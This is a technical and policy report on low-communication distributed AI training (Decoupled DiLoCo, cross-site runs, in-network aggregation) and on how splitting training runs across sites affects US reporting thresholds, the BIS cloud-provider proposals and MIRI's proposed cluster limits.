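This flexibility makes the outcome depend on which learner finishes first, so running the same step twice could give different results. For Gemini Ultra, Google relied on exact repetition to find chips that silently produced wrong numbers. Decoupled DiLoCo logs every exchange, and Google can replay the log to get a bit-for-bit identical result.

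### The run across four US regions

Google tested the method over real distances with the 12-billion-parameter model, placing one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a bandwidth of 2 to 5 gigabits per second between the regions, which existing connections between datacenters can provide.

At 16 bits per parameter, the full model is 24 gigabytes and would take 38 to 96 seconds to send over such a link. Sending a twenty-fourth of it would take 1.6 to 4 seconds. In Google's run, each exchange fitted within a single training step, and training was about as fast as with all eight learners in one datacenter.

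Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a developer planning a large synchronous run would arrange for more bandwidth first. NVIDIA's synchronous test between Chicago and Virginia lost only about 4% of its speed. Google's run shows that a developer can train across the country on its existing links, but it does not show that cross-country training requires giving up synchronous training. Google reported the run's speed but not its benchmark scores, so the evidence on quality comes from other experiments.

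### Simulated links, failures and extra chips

Google simulated training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight datacenters, with one-second steps. To keep the chips calculating 95% of the time, data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second of bandwidth, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3, or 0.84 with 4-bit numbers. In a separate training test, 4-bit numbers raised the model's prediction error by only 0.09%, but 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%, so there is little room for further compression of this simple kind.

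Google's failure tests combined real training with simulated chip failures. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a system of 1.2 million chips would have a failure every 26 seconds. The researchers trained on thousands of real chips at most and shrank the batches whenever simulated chips failed. The table gives the share of the chips' time that went into useful training.

| Simulated chips | Data parallelism | Data parallelism that drops failed slices | 8 learners | 16 learners |
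| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

Eight learners with 1.2 million chips in total do as well as a single group of 150,000, because each learner is a group of 150,000 and a failure interrupts only one of them. It is fairer to compare the 88% with 58% than with the 27% Douillard uses in Google's announcement, because Google could already drop failed slices when it trained Gemini 2.5. The advantage also shrinks if chips fail less often than once a year.

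Google also tried adding chips partway through training, as a developer might do if datacenters elsewhere had spare capacity at night. Four learners trained a 2-billion-parameter model continuously, while others joined and left in a simulated day-night cycle. Total computation stayed the same. Going from four learners to eight during the busy periods cut training time by 25%, and going to 16 cut it by 38%, as one would expect if joining took no time. With data parallelism, going to the equivalent of eight learners made training 2% slower, and going to 16 cut the time by only 20%. A new data-parallel site has to receive the model's full state before training can continue, and each step then takes longer because of the extra distance. Benchmark scores were about the same in all runs.

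### Quality compared with ordinary training

For most of its quality tests, Google trained smaller versions of Gemma 4 on text and images. Decoupled DiLoCo had eight learners. The figures are average scores on seven text tests and seven image tests.

| Model and training text | Text: data parallelism | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Images: data parallelism | Images: Decoupled DiLoCo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
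| 5 billion parameters, 72 billion tokens | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion parameters, 141 billion tokens | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 5 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 2 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

Douillard and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform equally well at every size. This slightly overstates the results of the two shorter runs, where data parallelism did better on 13 of the 14 image results. The difference disappeared in the runs with more training text, which is a good sign for infrequent synchronisation because frontier developers train on far more text than that. Simulated failures didn't noticeably lower the scores.

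The researchers also gave the 5-billion-parameter models the same light post-training. The DiLoCo model then scored higher than the ordinary one on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8) but lower on a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4). Gaps this large in opposite directions probably reflect noise in such tests more than an effect of DiLoCo.

The number of learners may matter more. With a small model trained on little text, going from eight to 16 learners lowered the average image score from 37.6 to 33.6, even with Google's improved averaging. Google expects larger models and more text to shrink this drop, but Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design has 23 sites, and Google didn't test that many learners.

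### Core Automation's run between distant clusters

Core Automation's run used two clusters 9,000 miles apart, a much longer distance than in Google's run. No country's mainland is that wide, so the clusters were almost certainly in different countries. They had different equipment, and the link between them carried 25 gigabits per second.

The link is too slow for synchronising at every step. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange of a 32-billion-parameter model sends 64 gigabytes (512 gigabits) and takes about 20 seconds. A thousand GPUs as fast as the ones Meta used for Llama 3 would process a batch of 4 million tokens in about two seconds, so if they synchronised after every batch they would be idle about 90% of the time. If they synchronised every 24 steps, as in Google's experiments, they would have about 46 seconds for each exchange and could complete it while training continued.

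Distance adds very little time. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel 14,500 kilometres through fibre, less than half a percent of the 20 seconds. By the formula for synchronisation time, moving the clusters side by side would hardly speed up synchronisation unless the link also became faster.

Core Automation's model needed about 1% fewer bits per byte than a model trained the standard way with the same amount of computation. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Even a small improvement is surprising, because one would expect infrequent synchronisation to make a model slightly worse. The result is plausible, since Google's 2-billion-parameter model also did a little better with DiLoCo after 1.3 trillion tokens. But a better choice of settings could also produce a 1% gain, so a single comparison can't show whether the method itself improves training.

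Google's test with two generations of TPU suggests that infrequent synchronisation can keep both clusters busy even if one is faster. A developer could therefore combine whatever chips it can get in each country.

The run means regulators can learn little about what a single developer can do from the distance between its sites. Kryś and colleagues suggested that the volume of traffic between sites might reveal compute structuring, but the run's steady flow of a few gigabits per second is much harder to notice than the terabits per second that synchronous training needs.

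### Moving some of the work into the network

A developer could also reduce the network traffic each exchange requires. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (Shah and Blier, 2026) proposes equipment that copies and adds up the sites' results as they cross a long-distance network.

If eight sites send their parameters directly to one another, each sends seven copies and receives seven. With multicast, a site sends one copy and the network duplicates it where the routes divide. Near each destination, a programmable chip called an FPGA adds up the incoming streams, so the site receives only one total. Datacenters already use both techniques, but streams from distant sites arrive at different times, so the FPGA has to hold partial sums while it waits. The FPGA that Shah and Blier describe has 32 gigabytes of fast memory, enough for about a third of a second of traffic at 800 gigabits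 per second.

The new equipment would reduce traffic by a smaller share if it replaced a ring all-reduce. Each site in a ring of eight sends only 1.75 models' worth of data, so the equipment would cut that traffic by less than half. The bigger benefit may be lower latency, because data in such a ring has to make 14 hops one after another.

Multicast can't use the standard internet method for ensuring that every packet arrives. The proposal accepts some losses before the FPGA, where a missing packet contains only one site's contribution to a few parameters. After the FPGA, a packet contains the whole group's contributions, so the FPGA keeps a copy and can resend it over the short final stretch.

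The second part of the proposal is a schedule in which sites exchange results in small groups that change every round. Software chooses the groups to suit the links. With seven sites, for example, two groups of three might exchange results while one site sits out, and the next round might have one group of three and two pairs. Information from each site reaches the others over several rounds. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* likewise replaces exact agreement between sites with partial mixing. In tests on models of up to about a billion parameters, this kept the chips much busier than DiLoCo did, and training progress was comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched it.

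Shah and Blier demonstrate their schedules on a simulated nine-city network based on DoubleZero's own. They work for the DoubleZero Foundation, so they have a stake in the idea. Their equipment could make synchronisation cheaper, but it would require a network under common control, since the operators of the public internet don't coordinate multicast.

### Reinforcement learning across datacenters

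Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its answers get, is easier to divide than pre-training. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ByteDance and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that generating answers can take more than 90% of the training time. A developer can therefore move most of the work to another datacenter while updating the model in one place.

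The traffic is also lighter. Prompts and answers are text, so they take up little space. The new parameters can run to terabytes, but the updating site sends them out only once every few minutes to tens of minutes. Sending one terabyte every ten minutes takes an average of 13 gigabits per second, which would fit on Core Automation's link. Synchronous pre-training with a one-terabyte gradient and six-second steps would need a hundred times that bandwidth. The chips that generate answers also don't have to combine their results with one another, and because there is only one up-to-date version of the model, there are no diverged copies to reconcile.

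Even so, the transfer can waste a lot of time, because chips can't generate answers with a half-updated model and one terabyte takes more than five minutes to send at 25 gigabits per second. If hundreds of GPUs at the distant site all fetched their parameters across the slow link, the wait would be far longer.

TensorHub keeps a list of which GPUs hold which version of the model. A GPU that needs a new version reads it directly from the memory of another GPU that has it, preferably one nearby. Once a copy has reached another datacenter, the other GPUs there can get the parameters locally. In a test with several datacenters, this cut the time that answer-generating GPUs spent waiting by up to 19 times compared with other transfer methods. That figure doesn't measure overall training speed. ByteDance uses TensorHub in production for reinforcement learning, but this doesn't show that it splits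 its production runs between datacenters.

A developer can also avoid the wait by letting the distant chips keep using an older version of the model. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes an extreme case, in which Apple computers on ordinary internet connections generate answers for a trainer on an NVIDIA GPU. Their parameters are a few versions out of date and less precise than the trainer's, so the trainer trains on answers that its current model might not have given, and the training method has to correct for the difference.

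Fireworks AI's *How Fireworks scales frontier model training* describes work closer to commercial use. Fireworks provided the systems that generated answers for the reinforcement learning of Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor. The article also mentions groups of answer-generating machines in several regions, though Composer 2's training may not have used them.

### How far this is from frontier training

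The pre-training runs are still small. Core Automation's model has about a thirteenth as many parameters as Llama 3 405B, which came out in 2024, and Google's four-region model has about a thirty-fourth. Douillard and colleagues also cite Covenant-72B as a variant of DiLoCo. Contributors trained this 72-billion-parameter model together over the internet in 2026. It is larger than the other two models but still much smaller than Llama 3 405B.

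The gap in computation is wider. Google's largest quality test, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual estimate. Training Llama 3 405B took more than a thousand times as much. Google's results improve with model size and the amount of training text, so it is reasonable to expect the method to work at larger scales, but nobody has published a test near the frontier.

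None of the large American developers appears to have said that it pre-trained a released frontier model with DiLoCo or a similar method. Douillard describes Decoupled DiLoCo as practical for "production-level" pre-training but doesn't name a production model that used it, and the same post describes close synchronisation as highly effective for today's best models. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 describes synchronous training, and OpenAI's engineers discussed semi-synchronous training in 2025 only in relation to future runs.

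## The 2023 US executive order: thresholds on models and on datacenters

Google's and Core Automation's runs show that the sites of a single training run don't need to be close together or have a fast link between them. This is a problem for any law that defines a large cluster by where its machines are or how fast they are connected. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used both criteria. It also set a threshold for models, so it shows how splitting a run affects each kind of threshold.

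### What the order required

Under Section 4.2(a), the Secretary of Commerce had to require two kinds of report. The legal authority for both was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023).

The first duty applied to companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or showed that they intended to. Roughly, these are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at dangerous tasks, or could easily become so. A company had to tell the government about its current and planned training, and about how it protected that training from attack. It also had to report who held the model's parameters, how it guarded them, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and other flaws.

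The second duty applied to any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The owner had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, even if the owner never trained a model. A cloud provider would have had to report any large enough cluster it rented out, while a developer that rented all its chips would probably have had to report only its models.

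Section 4.2(b) left Commerce to define which models and clusters counted, and set thresholds to use in the meantime. The model-based threshold was more than 10^26 operations in training, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster had to meet three conditions:

1. The machines were all in a single datacenter.
2. They were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s".
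3. Together, they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

"Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of fast links joins them, even if they have no direct link.

The two thresholds match fairly well, because a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s running at 40% of its maximum speed would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Both were high for their time. Llama 3 405B, released nine months after the order, was trained with 38% of the operations in the model threshold, on 16,384 GPUs with about 16% of the capacity in the datacenter threshold.

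Section 4.2(b) listed the two thresholds separately, so a developer could cross either without crossing the other. Harned writes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the 10^26 threshold applied only to training in a single datacenter above the cluster threshold. That is true of section 4.2(c), which dealt with foreign customers of American cloud providers, but not of section 4.2(b). Harned is right that distributed training might have let a developer avoid the duties on clusters.

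### The 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first collected this information through a mandatory survey, which it sent to developers on 26 January 2024. On 11 September, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024).

| | Order of October 2023 | Proposal of September 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Companies developing the models, and anyone with a large cluster | US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and individuals in the US |
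| Model-based threshold | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Location of a cluster's machines | One datacenter | No condition |
| Connection between them | Data center networking above 100 Gbit/s | Data center networking above 300 Gbit/s |
| Capacity of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
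| Timing | Ongoing | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months |

After each notification, BIS would send the company more detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies, all of them large, and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the rule would only have let BIS collect information, not require any particular safety measure. Steptoe also noted that the proposal covered foreign branches of US companies but didn't mention subsidiaries, which suggests that they weren't covered. If so, a foreign subsidiary might not have had to report a training run, even one that used far more than 10^26 operations.

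The order counted all the computation used to train a model, while the proposal counted the computation in a "training run". Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but neither phase is above it alone. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including pre-training and later fine-tuning. It could have treated the two phases as one process, but the developer could have argued that they were two. Dividing one phase among several sites wouldn't have reduced the computation counted, because the sites would still be carrying out one process.

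### Whether a long-haul link counts as data center networking

The meaning of "data center networking" hardly mattered under the order, because machines had to be in one datacenter to count toward the threshold together. BIS removed that condition in its proposal but kept the phrase, which the proposal's list of definitions doesn't explain.

One could read the phrase narrowly, as meaning only the network inside a datacenter. Engineers usually distinguish "scale-out" networks, which are within a cluster, from "scale-across" networks, which connect sites. Even under this reading, dropping the condition about location would have had a purpose, because it would have covered clusters like Meta's, in which one training network connects five buildings.

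A broader reading would include any network that joins datacenters. The proposal's introduction supports this reading, because it describes clusters as machines connected by "networking of over 300 Gbit/s" without the words "data center". But the text of the rule includes those words, and it would normally carry more weight than the introduction. BIS had asked for comments on the thresholds, so it could have settled the question in a final rule.

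Even under the broad reading, it is unclear whether the threshold of 300 gigabits per second applies to the whole link between two sites or to the connection available to each machine. If Microsoft gave its Atlanta site all of Azure's wide-area capacity, the whole link would be far above the threshold, but a server with eight GPUs would get only about 96 gigabits per second.

Low-communication training can stay below the threshold either way. The links in Core Automation's and Google's runs carried at most 25 gigabits per second. A rule that defines a cluster by its fast network would cover neither run, however large the sites were in total.

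### Four sites with 30,000 chips each

An NVIDIA H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 of them. Suppose a developer trains one model at four linked sites with 30,000 H100s each. Each site can perform about 3 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the order's threshold for clusters. At 40% utilisation, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3, the four sites together perform 4.75 × 10^19 useful operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 24 days.

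Under the order, nobody would have had to report any of the four sites as a large cluster. But the developer would have had to report the model before training began, because the duty covered planned training. Moving the sites further apart or renting them from different companies wouldn't have changed this.

The developer could also avoid the facility-based threshold by training at only one of the four sites, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 97 days. The threshold could therefore miss models above 10^26 operations even when developers trained each model at one site.

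The datacenter threshold can show who has enough hardware to train such a model quickly. BIS wrote that the government needed to know how many companies were developing dual-use foundation models, planned to, or had "the computing hardware necessary" to do so. A cluster's owner would have to report it even if nobody had yet decided what to train there. The government would learn the cluster's location, which it would need for any inspection. The drawback is that the threshold also covers clusters used only to answer users' questions, since it depends on what the chips could do, not on how the owner uses them.

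Reports on clusters also provide a check on developers. If all 120,000 chips were at one site belonging to a cloud provider, the provider would have to report them, and officials could ask which customer was using them and for what. If the chips were divided equally among four sites, each owned by a different provider, none of the providers would have to report anything, and each would see only a quarter of the computation. The developer would still have to report the model, but this duty would be harder to enforce because no other report would reveal the run if the developer failed to comply.

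The 2024 proposal might have restored this check. The four sites have a joint capacity of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, which is above the threshold if they count as one cluster. With a model and batches like Llama 3 405B's, sending the gradient once per step would take about 8 terabits per second. That is well above the proposal's network limit, if BIS counted links between sites and measured their total speed. Low-communication training can cut this traffic 96-fold, to an average of about 80 gigabits per second, which is below the limits in both the order and the proposal. However, such training is untested at this scale.

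The proposal also left unclear who would have reported the joint cluster. It applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. If four providers owned the sites, each would possess only its own 30,000 chips, and the developer using all 120,000 might not possess any.

Whether a site exceeded the facility-based threshold also depended on how one counted operations. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and neither the order nor the proposal specified which to use. NVIDIA's highest advertised figure is double the 8-bit speed because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. By that figure, each of the four sites would have just exceeded the order's threshold. The proposal ruled out counting sparsity, which would have kept each site below the threshold even with 8-bit numbers.

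Newer chips make a fixed threshold easier to reach. A GB200 GPU can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so 40,000 of them would reach it. They would need 72 megawatts at 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, the figure for Meta's large cluster. Microsoft's Atlanta site, which has enough power for about 330,000 GPUs, would be at roughly eight times the threshold. Four sites with 30,000 GB200s each would individually be below it, although together they could perform 10^26 operations in about ten days. Under both the order and the proposal, Commerce was expected to update the figures as technology changed, but raising the cluster threshold to keep up with faster chips would also have made it easier to split a training run across clusters that each stayed below it.

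### What is left of these duties in late 2026

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, along with dozens of others listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Another order that month, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review every action that agencies had taken under the revoked order.

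BIS doesn't appear to have finalized its proposal or formally withdrawn it. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed the proposal as not yet final that November. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which the order's revocation didn't affect, so a later administration might try to revive it under that law.

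Companies no longer appear to have a general federal duty to report a large AI cluster or a training run above a set size. The federal government still uses datacenter size to decide which projects can get financial support. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes an order that offers loans, grants and tax incentives to projects including datacenters that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. That much power could supply about 56,000 GB200s at 1.8 kilowatts each, which would exceed the 2023 reporting threshold for clusters.

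Export controls contain the closest thing to a facility-based duty. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced AI chips for datacenters they know will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so splitting the chips among connected sites doesn't necessarily avoid it. But the duty depends on who the customers are, so an American developer that trained its own model on 120,000 chips wouldn't need a licence under this provision.

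Recent federal policy on frontier models has been voluntary. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a 2 June order that set up a voluntary framework for them. Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. The administration finalised the framework in August but hadn't published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The framework's criteria might include the amount of computation used in training, but outsiders can't check this. An assessment shortly before release would also come too late for the government to learn about a training run while it was in progress.

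In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The disclosures would cover research methods, so they wouldn't replace the lost reports on where large clusters are and who owns them.

The developer in the four-site example would therefore have no general federal duty today to report its model or its clusters. It might still have duties under state or EU laws that set thresholds for models.

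### Whether a much lower threshold would help

If four sites of 30,000 chips each fall below a threshold of 100,000, an obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely, has proposed an extreme version of this. Its draft international agreement would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and a coalition of states led by the US and China would monitor its use. Sixteen H100s would fit in two ordinary servers of the kind Meta used for Llama 3, and have about 1/6,300 of the computing capacity set as the threshold in the 2023 order.

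The definition in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) also covers more kinds of connection than the order's did. It treats chips as a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between their machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". MIRI chose 25 gigabits because it is slower than the connections in AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a datacenter. Core Automation's link ran at exactly this speed, so it wouldn't have exceeded the limit, but its two clusters would have met the third condition because they were training one model. That condition also avoids the uncertainty about "data center networking", because it depends on what the chips do together rather than the kind of cable between them.

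All four sites in the example would have to register, since each has nearly 1,900 times as many chips as MIRI's limit allows. The developer could stay below the 2023 threshold by dividing its 120,000 chips between just two sites. It would need at least 7,500 separate clusters to keep each one within MIRI's limit, and linking them to train a model would still break the agreement.

Enforcement remains difficult because inspectors who found one small cluster would have to show that it was working with others, which its owner could deny. MIRI's research found that an evader might still be able to train a large model in secret by linking many clusters that were each too small to need registration. In April 2026, MIRI therefore added a second limit, so that a cluster must also register if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory limits how large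 a model a cluster can train by itself. Training Llama 3 405B, for example, needs about five times the new limit.

MIRI estimates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many clusters. This would make the run harder to fund and to hide, but not impossible, which is a weaker result than MIRI's claim that the change "closes the distributed training loophole". The estimates also come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to runs much larger than anyone has tried with these methods.

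MIRI's plan combines the threshold with other measures. Governments would locate most existing AI chips at the start and track them, so an evader would have few to hide. The agreement would protect and reward whistleblowers. A secret run would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of places, and any technician might report it. The US and China could also inspect suspicious sites, where they might find evidence linking one cluster to the rest. Tracking and inspections could expose a secret run at higher thresholds too, but a low threshold helps by forcing the evader to divide the chips among more places.

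The drawback of a low threshold is that it affects many more owners. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds in its 2024 proposal. A limit of two servers would also cover many universities, startups and ordinary businesses that have no plans to train a frontier model, and one of Fairwater's 72-GPU racks would be about eleven times the limit. MIRI might consider this acceptable, since its agreement is meant to stop dangerous training worldwide and would need inspectors anyway. Under a reporting rule like the 2023 order, most of the extra reports would be of little use. Regulators could cover the four-site run without lowering the threshold if they treated chips working on the same training run as one cluster, whatever the distance or bandwidth between them, and made the developer responsible for reporting the total.

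## The proposed US reporting rule for cloud providers

Section 4.2(a) of the 2023 executive order required developers and cluster owners to report for themselves, but the US government has little power over developers based abroad. In section 4.2(c), President Biden directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report on foreign developers that rent their chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the draft rules in January 2024 as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). US cloud providers would have had to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), Donald Trump ordered the identity checks on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, and Joe Biden added the requirement to report AI training.

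At the time, US export controls didn't stop a datacenter from renting computing power to customers in countries where it couldn't have shipped the chips without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The training reports wouldn't have stopped these rentals either, but the government would have learned about the largest ones.

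### What providers would have had to do

The rules covered "infrastructure as a service", which means rented computing equipment on which customers can run their own software. They applied to any American company that offered it, including resellers, but not to the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. BIS counted about 25 direct providers in the US.

Under the proposed rule, a provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and ask who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. If any of these people or companies were foreign, the provider would have had to verify their identity and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same.

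The proposed rule required providers to report AI training as well as check customers' identities. A provider had 15 days to report a transaction that it knew had led, or could lead, to a foreign person training a covered model. The report had to include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the planned start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's methods for protecting the model's parameters. Providers with good programmes against abuse could get an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

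BIS gave four examples of transactions that a provider would have to report. In one, an American cloud company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits. In another, a model isn't covered when training starts but becomes covered after the developer changes its plans. In a third, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in someone else's building. That company, not the building's owner, would have to report the training. The duty therefore depended on who the customer was and what the customer was training, and the size of the facility mattered only if the definition of a covered model included it.

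### Status in 2026

BIS took comments until 29 April 2024 and doesn't appear to have issued a final rule or withdrawn the proposal since. An online tracker still listed no final rule for the proposal in February 2026, though such trackers can be incomplete.

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed the instruction that the training reports were based on. The identity checks are based on Trump's 2021 order, so BIS could probably still finalise them without the reports. BIS has since added customer checks to some export rules. For example, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) on exports of certain chips to China requires recipients to screen for unauthorised remote users.

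### The single-datacenter condition

The order left Commerce to decide which models were large enough to report, and section 4.2(c)(iii) gave an interim definition. It combined the model and cluster thresholds, which were separate in section 4.2(b). A model counted only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster with machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter", linked at over 100 gigabits per second and capable of 10^20 operations per second.

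The table applies this definition to four runs on NVIDIA H100s.

| Chips | Total operations | Capacity of the largest site, per second | Covered by the interim definition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120,000 at one site | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^20 | Yes |
| 30,000 at each of four sites | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^19 | No |
| 30,000 at each of ten sites | 10^27 | 3 × 10^19 | No |
| 110,000 at one site and 20,000 at another | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^20 | Probably |

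The run at ten sites would take about 97 days at 40% utilisation and use ten times the threshold number of operations, but it would fall outside the definition. It would do so even if one provider owned all ten sites and knew what the customer was doing. An American developer would still have had to report the same run itself under section 4.2(a).

The wording of the definition makes the last row less certain. It refers to a cluster that "has a set of machines" in one datacenter, which could include a larger cluster with some of its machines elsewhere. On this reading, splitting a run avoids the definition only if every site is below 10^20 operations per second. A run across Microsoft's two Fairwater sites would then meet the definition, since the Atlanta site alone is far above that level.

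The January 2024 proposal omits the single-datacenter condition. It defines a covered model as one that has "the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model" or other worrying technical features, and that could help with cyberattacks. Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that BIS planned to publish the exact conditions later. The only example BIS gave was the amount of computation used in pre-training, which doesn't depend on where the chips are.

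But BIS didn't clearly abandon the condition either. The order's interim definition was to apply until Commerce set its own, so a final rule without any figures could have left the condition in force. BIS has since written a definition that covers several sites. Its November 2026 export rule includes "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to work as a unified whole.

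### What each provider can see

Dropping the condition would have solved the problem for a run at several sites of one provider. A run divided among several providers is harder to cover, because none of them sees all of it. Dividing a run to avoid oversight is called compute structuring. The term comes from banking, where structuring means splitting a large cash deposit into parts too small for the bank to report. A developer that rents from two companies because neither has enough chips isn't structuring, but a regulator would have the same difficulty seeing the whole run.

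A foreign developer could divide the four-site run in the table equally among four American providers. Each provider would supply 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the model threshold, and only the developer would know that the total is 1.2 × 10^26.

The proposal might have covered this run if the providers had known about one another. Their duty depended on the model the customer was training, so a provider that knew its 30,000 chips were doing a quarter of a larger run would arguably have had to report it. BIS defined knowledge to include awareness that something was very likely, and a provider couldn't escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. But if a provider honestly believed the customer was training a smaller model, it would have had nothing to report.

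The proposal didn't require anyone to add the shares together. Providers would have sent BIS an annual certificate stating how many customers they had and describing their tools for detecting large training runs. The certificates wouldn't have included the amount of computing each customer used, so BIS couldn't have worked out the total from them.

Providers would also have had to limit outsiders' access to their customer records, although they could share information about threats with one another. BIS described a voluntary consortium in which providers would pool data, with privacy protections, to detect malicious activity. The consortium might have been able to match customers across clouds, but BIS didn't propose using it to add up training runs.

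The proposal did not specifically prohibit structuring a run to avoid a training report. Its definition of a transaction included arrangements designed to get around "special measures", which are bans or conditions that Commerce could impose on certain foreign customers, but the proposal had no matching language for training reports.

One remedy would be to require providers to report a customer's large-scale computing well before it reaches the threshold for a model. If the reporting level were 10^25 operations per customer, all four providers in the example would report, and BIS could add up the figures for each customer. To avoid being reported, the developer would have to split the training among at least 12 providers, about half the number of direct providers that BIS counted in the US. Each report would take little work, since BIS estimated that a training report would take a provider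 about 20 minutes. However, providers would have to tell the government about many customers whose models were far below the threshold.

### How feasible and how likely it is

Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training makes compute structuring "significantly more feasible than before". With a model and batches like Llama 3 405B's, synchronous training at the four sites would need about 8 terabits per second, and rival cloud companies don't normally have dedicated links that fast between their datacenters. Kryś and colleagues estimate that DiLoCo and similar methods reduce the traffic by a factor of up to 500, which would bring the average down to about 16 gigabits per second. They also think that work on identifying customers and monitoring what they run is too slow to keep up with the risk.

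However, they say they are uncertain how likely anyone is to try it. There are several practical reasons to expect it to be rare, at least for the largest models.

Providers would be unlikely to overlook contracts of this size. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, a quarter of the example run would cost about $42 million. A provider would normally negotiate such a rental individually and want to know who the customer was and whether it could pay. The proposal would also have given the provider a financial reason to ask what the chips were for, since the maximum civil penalty was $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For this contract, the maximum would be about $84 million.

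Splitting the run would also cost the developer more than renting from one provider. Its engineers would have to make the software work on several clouds with different networks and perhaps different chips, and it might lose discounts for large orders. The developer would also rely on a training method that nobody has publicly tested at this scale. A failed run could cost far more than complying with a reporting rule, which alone wouldn't have prevented the training.

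A developer also has few companies to split a run among. BIS said four large providers dominate the market, so officials who suspected structuring could ask all four about the same customer. But this works only for providers under the regulator's authority. A foreign company renting out chips abroad would have no duty to report unless it was reselling American services.

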